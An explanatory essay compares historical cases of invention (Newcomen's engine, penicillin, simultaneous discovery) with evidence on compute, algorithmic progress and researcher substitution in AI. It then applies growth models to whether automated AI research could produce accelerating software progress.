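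Textile mills might have attracted the mechanics, rather than the other way round. Kelly and colleagues therefore also predicted later skill from the cost of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century, before most of the mills existed. The results barely changed. This is decent evidence, although it comes from only 41 counties, and apprenticeships may have been cheap in some places because people there were poor.

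The effect of low wages does not necessarily contradict Allen, because he compares Britain with other countries, and a wage that was low for England could still be high for Europe. A more serious problem for him is their claim that unskilled labour was no cheaper in France once they allowed for how much each worker produced. If an Englishman earns twice as much as a Frenchman and does twice the work, a machine that replaces him saves no more in wages than one that replaces two Frenchmen.

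The weak effect of banks suggests that a lack of capital didn't determine which counties industrialized. But many early mill owners financed their mills with their own profits and money from relatives, so the number of local banks is a poor measure of how much they could invest. Water supplied about 70 percent of industrial power in 1800 and steam about 20 percent, so coal mattered less as a source of power than people often assume. Kelly and colleagues argue that coal mattered more as a source of cheap heat for metalworking, which trained the mechanics.

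### What Newcomen needed

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 shows how knowledge, skill and prices worked together. A boiler filled a cylinder with steam, and a squirt of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The weight of the atmosphere then pushed a piston down, which raised a pump at the other end of a beam.

Allen traces the science to Galileo, who was studying how to drain mines when he noticed that suction pumps couldn't lift water more than about 30 feet. He suspected that air had weight. His secretary, Evangelista Torricelli, confirmed this in the 1640s with the first mercury barometer. Otto von Guericke then showed that when he pumped the air out from under a piston, the atmosphere pushed it down hard enough to lift weights. Denis Papin got the same effect by condensing steam, which removed the need for an air pump. Allen dates this to 1675, but Papin didn't publish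 the idea until 1690.

Historians disagree about how much of this science Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, had read. According to Kelly and colleagues, he had the idea before 1710 but couldn't get the engine to pump mines until about 1712, when skilled workmen near Birmingham helped him make the valves and other pump parts. The Swedish engineer Mårten Triewald later wrote that Newcomen had worked on the engine for ten years and got the idea of squirting cold water into the cylinder by accident, when some leaked in. If so, one of the engine's most important ideas came from development work that somebody had to pay for.

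In 1727, a Newcomen engine burned 44 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, so a 10-horsepower engine running day and night would burn almost 5 tons a day. A coal mine could use waste coal that nobody would buy, but few other places could afford to run the engine. Italians, Germans and Frenchmen had done most of the science, but Britain had Europe's largest mining industry and so the most reason to develop the engine.

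British engineers had reduced coal use to 3 pounds per horsepower-hour by 1847. At that rate, a 10-horsepower engine needed only about a third of a ton a day, so the price of coal no longer mattered much and other countries could use steam too.

Britain's coal trade took off around 1580, some 60 years before Torricelli's barometer. A mine owner in 1600 might have paid well for a steam engine, but nobody knew enough to design one. Missing knowledge therefore seems to better explain why the engine came so late, while cheap coal seems to better explain why it came in Britain. After Papin, the delay was mostly due to development and skill. James Watt had a similar problem with his improved engine. He built an experimental version in 1768 but struggled with a badly fitting cylinder until he moved to Birmingham in 1774.

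### Famous inventions, slow growth

The inventions had little effect on the whole economy at first. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) gives these estimates in percent a year.

| Period | Growth of capital | Growth of output per hour | From capital deepening | From TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.70 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
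| 1780–1800 | 1.50 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.59 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 3.00 | 1.11 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 0.72 | 1.34 |

TFP rose by only about 13 percent in total between 1760 and 1830. Economists in the early 1980s had put TFP growth after 1800 at 1.3 percent a year, but they relied on output estimates that later proved much too high. In *Productivity Growth during the English Industrial Revolution*, Antràs and Voth (2000) estimated TFP growth from wages and other prices instead of quantities, as Hsieh did for Singapore. They also found slow growth, with almost none before 1800.

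Growth was slow because the new machines affected only a small part of the economy. Crafts estimates that steam added at most 0.014 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. The figures are rough, especially for hours worked. Giedeman also objects that they are based on constant shares of income for labour, land and capital, although capital's share rose.

The timing counts against the idea that a surge of ordinary investment started the Industrial Revolution. Watt and Richard Arkwright, who developed a water-powered spinning machine, took out their famous patents in 1769, but capital grew more slowly than hours worked from 1760 to 1780. Capital deepening became important only after 1830, when firms had much better machines to buy. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2004) attributes the whole acceleration in labour productivity to new technology,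 if the capital that embodied it is included. This evidence doesn't refute Allen, because inventors spent far too little on development for it to show up in the national capital stock.

### Penicillin from mould to medicine

Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to his London laboratory in September 1928 and found that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on one of his dishes. He published the finding in June 1929 and mentioned only in passing that it might help treat patients. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, his assistants failed to isolate the active substance, penicillin, because it was too unstable. The biochemist Harold Raistrick also tried to isolate it and failed.

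Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford began serious work on penicillin in 1939. Norman Heatley extracted it by moving it from the mould's broth into a solvent and then back into water. In 1940 they showed that it protected mice from deadly bacteria. They grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns, processing up to 500 litres of fluid a week. In February 1941 they treated a policeman, Albert Alexander, who improved remarkably within days but died after the penicillin ran out.

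British chemical companies were busy with the war, so Florey and Heatley went to the United States that summer. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, increased the yield tenfold by feeding the mould corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn processing. Its scientists also looked for moulds that would grow throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface. The best one came from a cantaloupe in a Peoria market, and other laboratories improved it further with X-rays and ultraviolet light.

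Even so, the United States had enough penicillin to treat only 11 patients by June 1942. In 1943 the War Production Board took charge, chose 21 companies and gave them priority for building materials. Pfizer opened the first large plant using deep tanks in March 1944. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to about 1.7 trillion in 1944 and 6.8 trillion in 1945 (HistoryNet gives slightly different totals). By 1949 it was 133 trillion, and the price of 100,000 units had fallen from $20 in 1943 to less than 10 cents. American pharmacies could sell penicillin freely from March 1945, and British ones sold it on prescription from June 1946.

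Penicillin manufacturers had gone from one-litre flasks with yields below 1 percent to 10,000-gallon tanks with yields of 80 to 90 percent. One tank holds as much as about 38,000 flasks. If the yields were measured the same way, one tank produced as much penicillin as roughly 3 million flasks.

| Period | Main obstacle | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1939 | Nobody could purify penicillin, and few people tried | Knowledge, and a reason to pay for the work |
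| 1939–1941 | Oxford could make enough for only a few patients | Plant and better yields |
| 1941–1943 | The mould produced too little, especially in deep tanks | Knowledge |
| 1943–1945 | Few factories could use the new methods | Plant, materials and engineering |

The first delay is the hardest to classify. The Oxford team had enough penicillin to test on mice within about a year of starting in earnest, so a determined team could probably have done the same several years earlier. But many doctors doubted that a drug could cure bacterial infections inside the body until the first sulfa drugs did so in the mid-1930s. The research lacked money partly because people didn't know it was worth funding.

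In 1941 more money would have bought more bedpans for growing the mould, but corn-steep liquor raised output tenfold at very little cost, the same gain as adding nine factories to an existing one. The last delay was much more clearly due to a lack of investment, though companies also had to stop the tanks from foaming and avoid losing up to two-thirds of the penicillin during purification. Money alone couldn't get them all the equipment they needed, because they sometimes competed for it with the laboratories building the atomic bomb, according to MIT Technology Review.

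Uncertainty about future discoveries also discouraged investment. Some companies worried that if chemists found a way to make penicillin without mould, their new tanks would be worthless. Manufacturers were already mass-producing penicillin, without fully understanding what it was, when chemists established its structure in 1945.

### When several people have the same idea

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Famous examples include calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz) and natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace). If progress depended on rare individual insights, it should be uncommon for two people to make the same discovery at about the same time.

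Suppose a particular idea has a 1 in 500 chance of occurring to somebody in any year. After the first person has it, the chance that someone else will have it independently within five years is only about 1 percent. But if an earlier discovery makes the idea much easier and raises the yearly chance to 1 in 5, the chance of a second discoverer within five years is 67 percent. Frequent independent discoveries of the same idea within a few years therefore suggest that prerequisites mattered more than the rare individual.

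Those prerequisites can be equipment or ideas. Several astronomers independently observed sunspots around 1611, soon after the invention of the telescope. Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population before they independently arrived at natural selection. Simultaneous discovery is therefore evidence that discoveries don't depend on a lone genius, but it doesn't show whether investment or earlier insights were scarce.

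It doesn't make each discovery inevitable either. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to apples on a tree that blindfolded people reach for at random. Some apples go to one person, some to several, and others stay on the tree. Two years earlier, the sociologist Robert Merton had reported 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. In Price's model, the ratio of 179 to 51 implies about 0.85 people for each apple. Out of 1,000 apples, about 360 would go to one person and 210 to two or more, while 430 would stay on the tree.

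The same model gives a rough value for λ, the returns to simultaneous research effort. Doubling the number of people would raise the number of apples picked by 43 percent, from about 570 to 820, which implies a λ of about 0.5. The true λ could well be higher, because a discovery with three claimants is more likely to be listed than one with two, which makes duplication look more common than it is. The model also assumes that all the apples are equally easy to reach.

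Selection is a problem for the whole argument. Ogburn and Thomas looked for coincidences and didn't count the discoveries that only one person made, so their 148 cases could be a large or a tiny share of the total. Famous problems also attract more researchers, and therefore more coincidences, than obscure ones. The number of cases also depends on how broadly we describe an invention. For example, Papin and Newcomen both used condensing steam to move a piston, but only Newcomen built an engine that could drain a mine.

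Lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out discoveries that people could have made but didn't. Penicillin was nearly one of them. Ernest Duchesne, a French medical student, reported in 1897 that a related mould could protect animals from bacteria, but hardly anyone noticed. Fleming made his own observation 31 years later, and it took another decade before anyone turned it into a treatment.

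## Compute and ideas in AI research

Historians can't test how the eighteenth century would have gone without James Watt, but AI researchers can rebuild a ten-year-old language model and train it on modern chips. They also know or can estimate how much computing power (compute) and which methods developers used for hundreds of models. In this section, "investment" mostly means chips, both for training finished models and for running experiments.

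### Measuring better methods in compute

If an old training method needs 100 days on a set of chips and a new one reaches the same performance in 50 days on the same chips, the new method is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. Researchers call this a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Algorithmic progress is the growth of such gains over time. A model's "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by the gain.

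The simplest way to measure the gain from better methods is to pick a level of performance and see how much less compute it takes each year. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) showed in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that the estimate can change about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard. Better methods seem to matter little if the target is easy, because developers could have reached it with old methods and a little more compute. They seem to explain almost all the progress towards a hard target, which developers using old methods might not have reached on any realistic budget.

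Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a target by fitting one equation to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word of a text. In simplified notation, their equation is

loss = u / (N e^(mt))^p + v / (D e^(nt))^q

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), D is the amount of training text and t is time in years. Better methods make each parameter go further at rate m and each word of text at rate n, and the other letters are constants. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate m + n.

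Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient (later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023). The compute that developers actually used grew about a millionfold over the same years. Compute therefore contributed 20 of the 34 doublings in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of methods, and better methods contributed the other 14. When Ho and colleagues instead divided up the improvement between particular pairs of models, more compute accounted for 60 to 95 percent of it and better methods for the rest.

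They called the 22,000 a naive extrapolation. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000 anywhere in their data, and new methods tended to arrive with bigger budgets, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Their equation also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected in 2025 that this assumption is false and could bias the result. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

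### Taking the gain apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They ran ablations, replacing one component of a small modern language model at a time with an older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

The gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from moving a step that rescales the numbers inside the network. A better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) saved a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding each word's position saved a factor of 1.44. Changing the schedule for slowing the adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5 percent.

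The gains from individual components also didn't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to imitate an early version of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They suggest that the parts of a modern model suit each other, so putting one old part into it does more harm than that part did in the original model.

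They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. At this small scale, all the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. For three changes they couldn't test well, published estimates give further factors of about 2 for "mixture-of-experts" models (which use only part of the network for each word), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying all of these gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

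They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and found that the gap between the two grows with compute. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can push loss below a certain floor, which they put at 1.9. The loss above that floor was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. Halving this excess loss therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. They found hardly any difference in the exponent between early and modern transformers.

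Another change that helps more at larger scale is in how developers divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and others recommended putting most of any increase into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and others found that both should grow in the same proportion, to about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. This rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after their model.

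The table shows what these results imply at about 10^22 arithmetic operations, the compute that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
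| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88 percent of the gain, measured in doublings. Gundlach and colleagues reported a 6,930-fold total gain and a share close to 90 percent in their abstract for the ICML conference.

The total is very uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments with at most about 10^18 operations to budgets thousands of times as large. If the difference between the two exponents is up to 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even with curves that match the small experiments. The share is less uncertain, because the same two changes account for most of the gain throughout that range. But researchers have spent many years learning to train transformers well and far less time on large LSTMs, so the LSTM might do better if it received as much work. No one knows how many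 developers followed Kaplan's rule, either.

### Two ideas that needed compute

The transformer and Chinchilla scaling were ideas, although these results could suggest that compute was responsible for most of what looked like better methods. A developer who had kept buying chips for LSTMs would have missed most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute in notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the transformer's factor of 352 equals about four years of growth in compute.

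Their fitted curves can also be used to compare the effect of compute with that of the idea. The figures are for loss above the floor, and the right-hand column is extrapolated.

| | 10^16 operations | 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

A million times more compute removes 60 percent of the LSTM's excess loss. Switching to a transformer without adding compute removes 17 percent, and doing both removes 77 percent. By this measure, most of the improvement came from compute, and the transformer lowered loss by about the same amount at both scales. But an LSTM would need far more additional compute to match the transformer at the larger scale, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Larger solar factories and more efficient panels interacted in a similar way.

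The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year but never changes its methods. Compared with an LSTM, its methods seem to improve by 63 percent a year, because the LSTM's disadvantage grows with compute. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they stay twice as efficient, so measured progress is zero. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to treat the 63 percent as evidence of a steady supply of new ideas.

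Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much AI methods would have improved without growth in compute, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Between 2017 and 2025, methods became 21,400 times as efficient at the compute levels developers actually used, but only 155 times as efficient at a fixed 10^18 operations. At that fixed scale, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer.

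Compute may also have made good ideas easier to recognize. If a new design is only slightly better than the old one, a researcher who tunes it badly may see no benefit and drop it. At the scale of large modern models, even a badly tuned transformer would easily beat an LSTM. The hardest ideas to find are those that look worse in small experiments but would do better in large ones, and a laboratory without enough chips would probably never find them. Outsiders would then think the laboratory lacked insight when the problem was its equipment.

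Other evidence suggests that the small changes since 2017 mattered more than Gundlach and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 by 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain any of this. Training time also falls when chips get faster, though, so the gain from better methods may be smaller than 700-fold. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grew with compute. The estimated gains were 7-fold and 20-fold, compared with 2-fold in the table.

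### The part played by data

"Algorithmic progress" usually includes gains from better training text. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether a gain came from a method that learns more from the same text or from a developer finding better text.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the gains from better models and better text separately. They trained small models using combinations of publicly known model-building methods and publicly available text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better text reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The newest model and newest text together reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, much less than the almost threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

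Text quality may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so junk in its training text does harm, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text and still benefit. Patel and Han also think that compute savings understate what model research achieved, because much of that research went into keeping large training runs from failing or running out of memory, which let companies use more chips.

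Better data comes partly from insight, such as a filter that predicts which web pages will help in training, and partly from spending. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the measured gain in algorithms came from data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Some of the gains that the estimates attribute to better algorithms may therefore result from larger research budgets, which pay more people to produce useful work.

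Epoch AI's best guess is that AI software improves about tenfold a year, including gains from the training that follows the initial stage on general text. Its 80 percent range is twofold to fiftyfold, which covers nearly every view in the debate.

### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

The compute that researchers use to test ideas matters more to the question of what limits research than the compute that trains finished models. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, figures that Whitfill has called the best available. Salaries were therefore about 41 percent of the combined total, compared with about 70 percent in American R&D generally.

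Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and looked at how far companies shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to wages.

Companies bought so much more compute per employee that the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, was 2.58. At that value, the two would be strong substitutes, and a laboratory with plenty of talented researchers could make do with fewer chips.

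But the compute needed for a useful experiment may grow with the models. A trick that works in a tiny model can fail in a large one, so researchers may need tests close to the size of the best current models. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. They estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

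The same facts can lead to both answers. Suppose wages and staff stay constant while the price of compute falls by 90 percent, and a company increases both its research compute and the size of its training runs 380-fold. Compute per researcher has risen 380-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, which gives a σ of about 2.58. But a full-size experiment now takes 380 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 38 times as much. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, despite the higher cost, so σ appears to be 0.

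The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu knew the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when research spending was a third of training spending, and they applied it to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong. The estimate based on raw compute uses somewhat better data, but it changed a great deal when they took the size of training runs into account, which should not have happened if it were correct.

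Both also assume that companies could hire as many people as they wanted at the going wage. A laboratory that can't recruit fast enough may buy chips instead, which would look like a response to prices. Whitfill agreed in an online discussion that such hiring difficulties would bias the estimate.

With compute at 59 percent of costs, as in OpenAI's 2024 figures, ten times as many researchers using the same chips would raise research output 3.8-fold if σ is 2.58, 2.6-fold if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is 0.

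Before these estimates existed, people borrowed values of σ from other fields. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an Epoch AI post that used 0.7, an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing. Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, and the history of AI makes a low, constant σ for raw compute hard to believe. In a LessWrong discussion of that paper, a commenter estimated that compute for AI experiments had changed by a factor of about 10^8 in 13 years, and the number of researchers by only 10^3 to 10^4.

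Suppose the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ, were 0.5 and the two inputs were equally important today. In 2012, when compute was far scarcer relative to researchers, 1 percent more researchers would then have raised research output by less than 0.001 percent. Hiring them would not have been worth the money, yet laboratories hired more researchers and their work was productive, which is evidence against these assumptions. The evidence is weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number changed much less than raw compute did.

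### What would settle it

Most later work has not reduced this uncertainty. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only research input, partly because this makes the model easier to work with. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's role to future research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed and notes that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* suggests considering alternatives to the formula with a constant σ.

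In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best source of further evidence. A company could give two equally good teams the same total compute, limit one to small experiments and let the other run a few large ones, and then test each team's best ideas in a full-size model. If the small-experiment team did as well, raw compute would be the right measure of research input, and the case for easy substitution would be much stronger. If its ideas tended to fail at full size, the relevant input would be near-frontier experiments.

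To estimate σ itself, the company would also have to vary the number of researchers while holding compute fixed. That would be slow and expensive with human researchers, but the company could run 10, 100 or 1,000 copies of an AI system on the same problem, provided it counted the chips that run the copies separately from the chips that run their experiments. The estimate would apply to AI researchers rather than human ones, but the effect of AI researchers is the one in doubt.

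### What the companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that its model Claude had produced more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. But Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

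The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up the project much. If writing code takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI cuts that to zero, the project finishes only about 1.4 times as fast, even though AI wrote every line. The remaining time may go into deciding what to try or waiting for chips to become free. Anthropic's figures are consistent with either, so we can't tell from them whether compute or human judgement is the bottleneck.

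The companies reported all of these figures themselves. They decide what counts as leading a piece of work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The companies also have an interest in how advanced their systems appear to investors and governments.

Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reported gains from AI to make a rough estimate that, since coding agents appeared, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, has raised research productivity by about 9 percent. The gain per point also seems to be growing. To improve the estimate, they ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess part of that division for almost every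 company and year in their data.

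## What the evidence implies for AI-driven growth

AI companies' own figures don't show how much AI has sped up their research, but growth models can show what would follow if AI did speed it up. In the software loop, better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends mainly on how fast ideas get harder to find (β), how much extra research helps at a given moment (λ), and how well researchers can make up for missing equipment (σ). In the larger economic loop, AI and robots also do ordinary jobs, and the economy uses the extra output to build more of them. "Investment" means research equipment in the software loop and ordinary capital, including robots and chips, in the economic loop.

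### Better software on the same chips

Suppose AI systems do all the research at an AI company that has stopped buying chips. If they find a way to run the same AI on half the computing power, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort S therefore rises in proportion to A, which here means the efficiency of the software. Replacing S with A in the idea production function gives

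growth of A = θ A^λ A^(−β) = θ A^(λ−β)

Each 1 percent of progress adds AI researchers, which raises the growth rate by λ percent, but it also makes the next improvement harder, which lowers the growth rate by β percent. Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

The table shows how efficient the software becomes, relative to the start, if λ is 1 and efficiency initially grows at a rate of 100 percent a year. If that rate stayed constant, the software would be 2.7 times as efficient after one year and 148 times after five.

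| β | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | infinite | – |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 9.3 times | about 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | 2.5 times | 5.4 times | 32 times |
| 3 | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 3.3 times |

No software can become infinitely efficient, so that entry means only that the equation stops applying within two years. Growth speeds up when β is 0.9 and slows down when β is 1.2, but the two paths are still close together after one year, so a single year of data could easily be too little to tell them apart.

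With a β of 3, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy as a whole, automating research would raise growth only temporarily. Suppose AI multiplied research across the economy by ten, so that technology grew by 10 percent a year instead of 1, and research effort then rose in proportion to technology. Technology would double in 15 years, but its growth would by then have fallen to 2.5 percent a year. After 50 years, growth would be below 1 percent again.

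### Is β below 1 for software?

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares estimates of λ/β for software. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If it is above 1, the software loop speeds up.

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range | β if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |
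| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |

How quickly growth speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β, which past data can't establish.

Tadepalli's own figure of 1.07 is the growth rate of AI software efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, divided by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Counting only staff probably makes the ratio too high, because companies also had more and more chips for experiments. Suppose research compute grew fourfold a year and made up 59 percent of research costs, as in OpenAI's figures for 2024. With σ at 1, total research input then grew about 3.2-fold a year, and the ratio falls to 0.79. Some of the measured efficiency gain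 may also have come from larger data budgets or from methods that only help at large scale, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could not rely on either.

### When experiments run short

The software loop so far needs chips only to run AI researchers. If researchers also need chips for experiments, and the number of those chips is fixed, then 1 percent more researchers raises research output by less than 1 percent. The increase equals researchers' share of research costs, when companies spend their money sensibly. Growth therefore speeds up only if

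λ × researchers' share > β

If researchers' share is 41 percent and λ is 1, β has to be below 0.41, and none of the central estimates in the table is that low. The condition gets easier to meet over time if σ is above 1, because the share then rises as researchers become plentiful. If σ is below 1, the share falls towards zero, so growth must eventually slow down for any β above 0.

That can take a long time. Suppose β is only 0.2, λ is 1, and researchers and equipment start with equal shares. The table shows the growth rate of software efficiency as a multiple of its initial rate.

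| σ | When software is 4 times as efficient | When it is 256 times as efficient | Growth peaks when efficiency has risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 256-fold |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.3 | never |

With σ at 0.8, the shortage of equipment stops the acceleration, but only after efficiency has doubled eight times, which would already be a huge change. Of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58 is above every value in this table and the other, roughly zero, is below them all.

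Better software might also reduce the compute that a useful experiment takes. If it halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so the number of experiments can grow even when the stock of equipment is fixed. This helps only if small experiments are good enough, because a test on the largest model that the chips can train always takes all of them.

### The tasks that AI can't do

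AI doesn't yet do all of the research at any company. The usual model represents all research effort as a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into tasks, some of which only humans can do, and assumes that doing more of one task can't fully make up for doing too little of another.

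Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a similar model for research in any field. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold research back. His equations imply that if machines do tasks that make up 30 percent of a laboratory's budget, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, and the machines become infinitely good, the laboratory's rate of progress only doubles. If the machines' share were 90 percent, progress would be 100 times as fast. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last tasks.

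In Tadepalli's model, the software loop needs AI to quickly take over more tasks and to use less compute per task, both at a sufficient rate. If AI can't take over new tasks, the company ends up waiting for its human researchers, and if it does so without using less compute per task, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, halving the share of research that only humans can do raises maximum research output about sixfold.

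To estimate how fast that share is shrinking, he used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. He attributes 46 percent of the trend to better software and the rest to more compute, which a loop on fixed chips would not have.

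The estimates suggest that AI is taking over tasks more than fast enough for growth to accelerate without limit, while its cost is falling at about the rate required. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, growth accelerated this way in 49 percent of cases, a figure he warns is not a probability. The result depended more on how fast efficiency is improving than on all the other inputs combined. Growth never accelerated without limit in the fifth of cases with the slowest improvement, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

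His model deliberately leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so the 49 percent is probably too high. The assumption that AI can do every task below a certain length is also generous. METR's tests consist mostly of software and research tasks that can be defined in advance and scored, unlike the work of choosing a research direction.

### How many researchers can work at once

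No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it before repeating the process. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard growth models allow such a jump if there are enough researchers. In these models, even with λ below 1, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, without limit.

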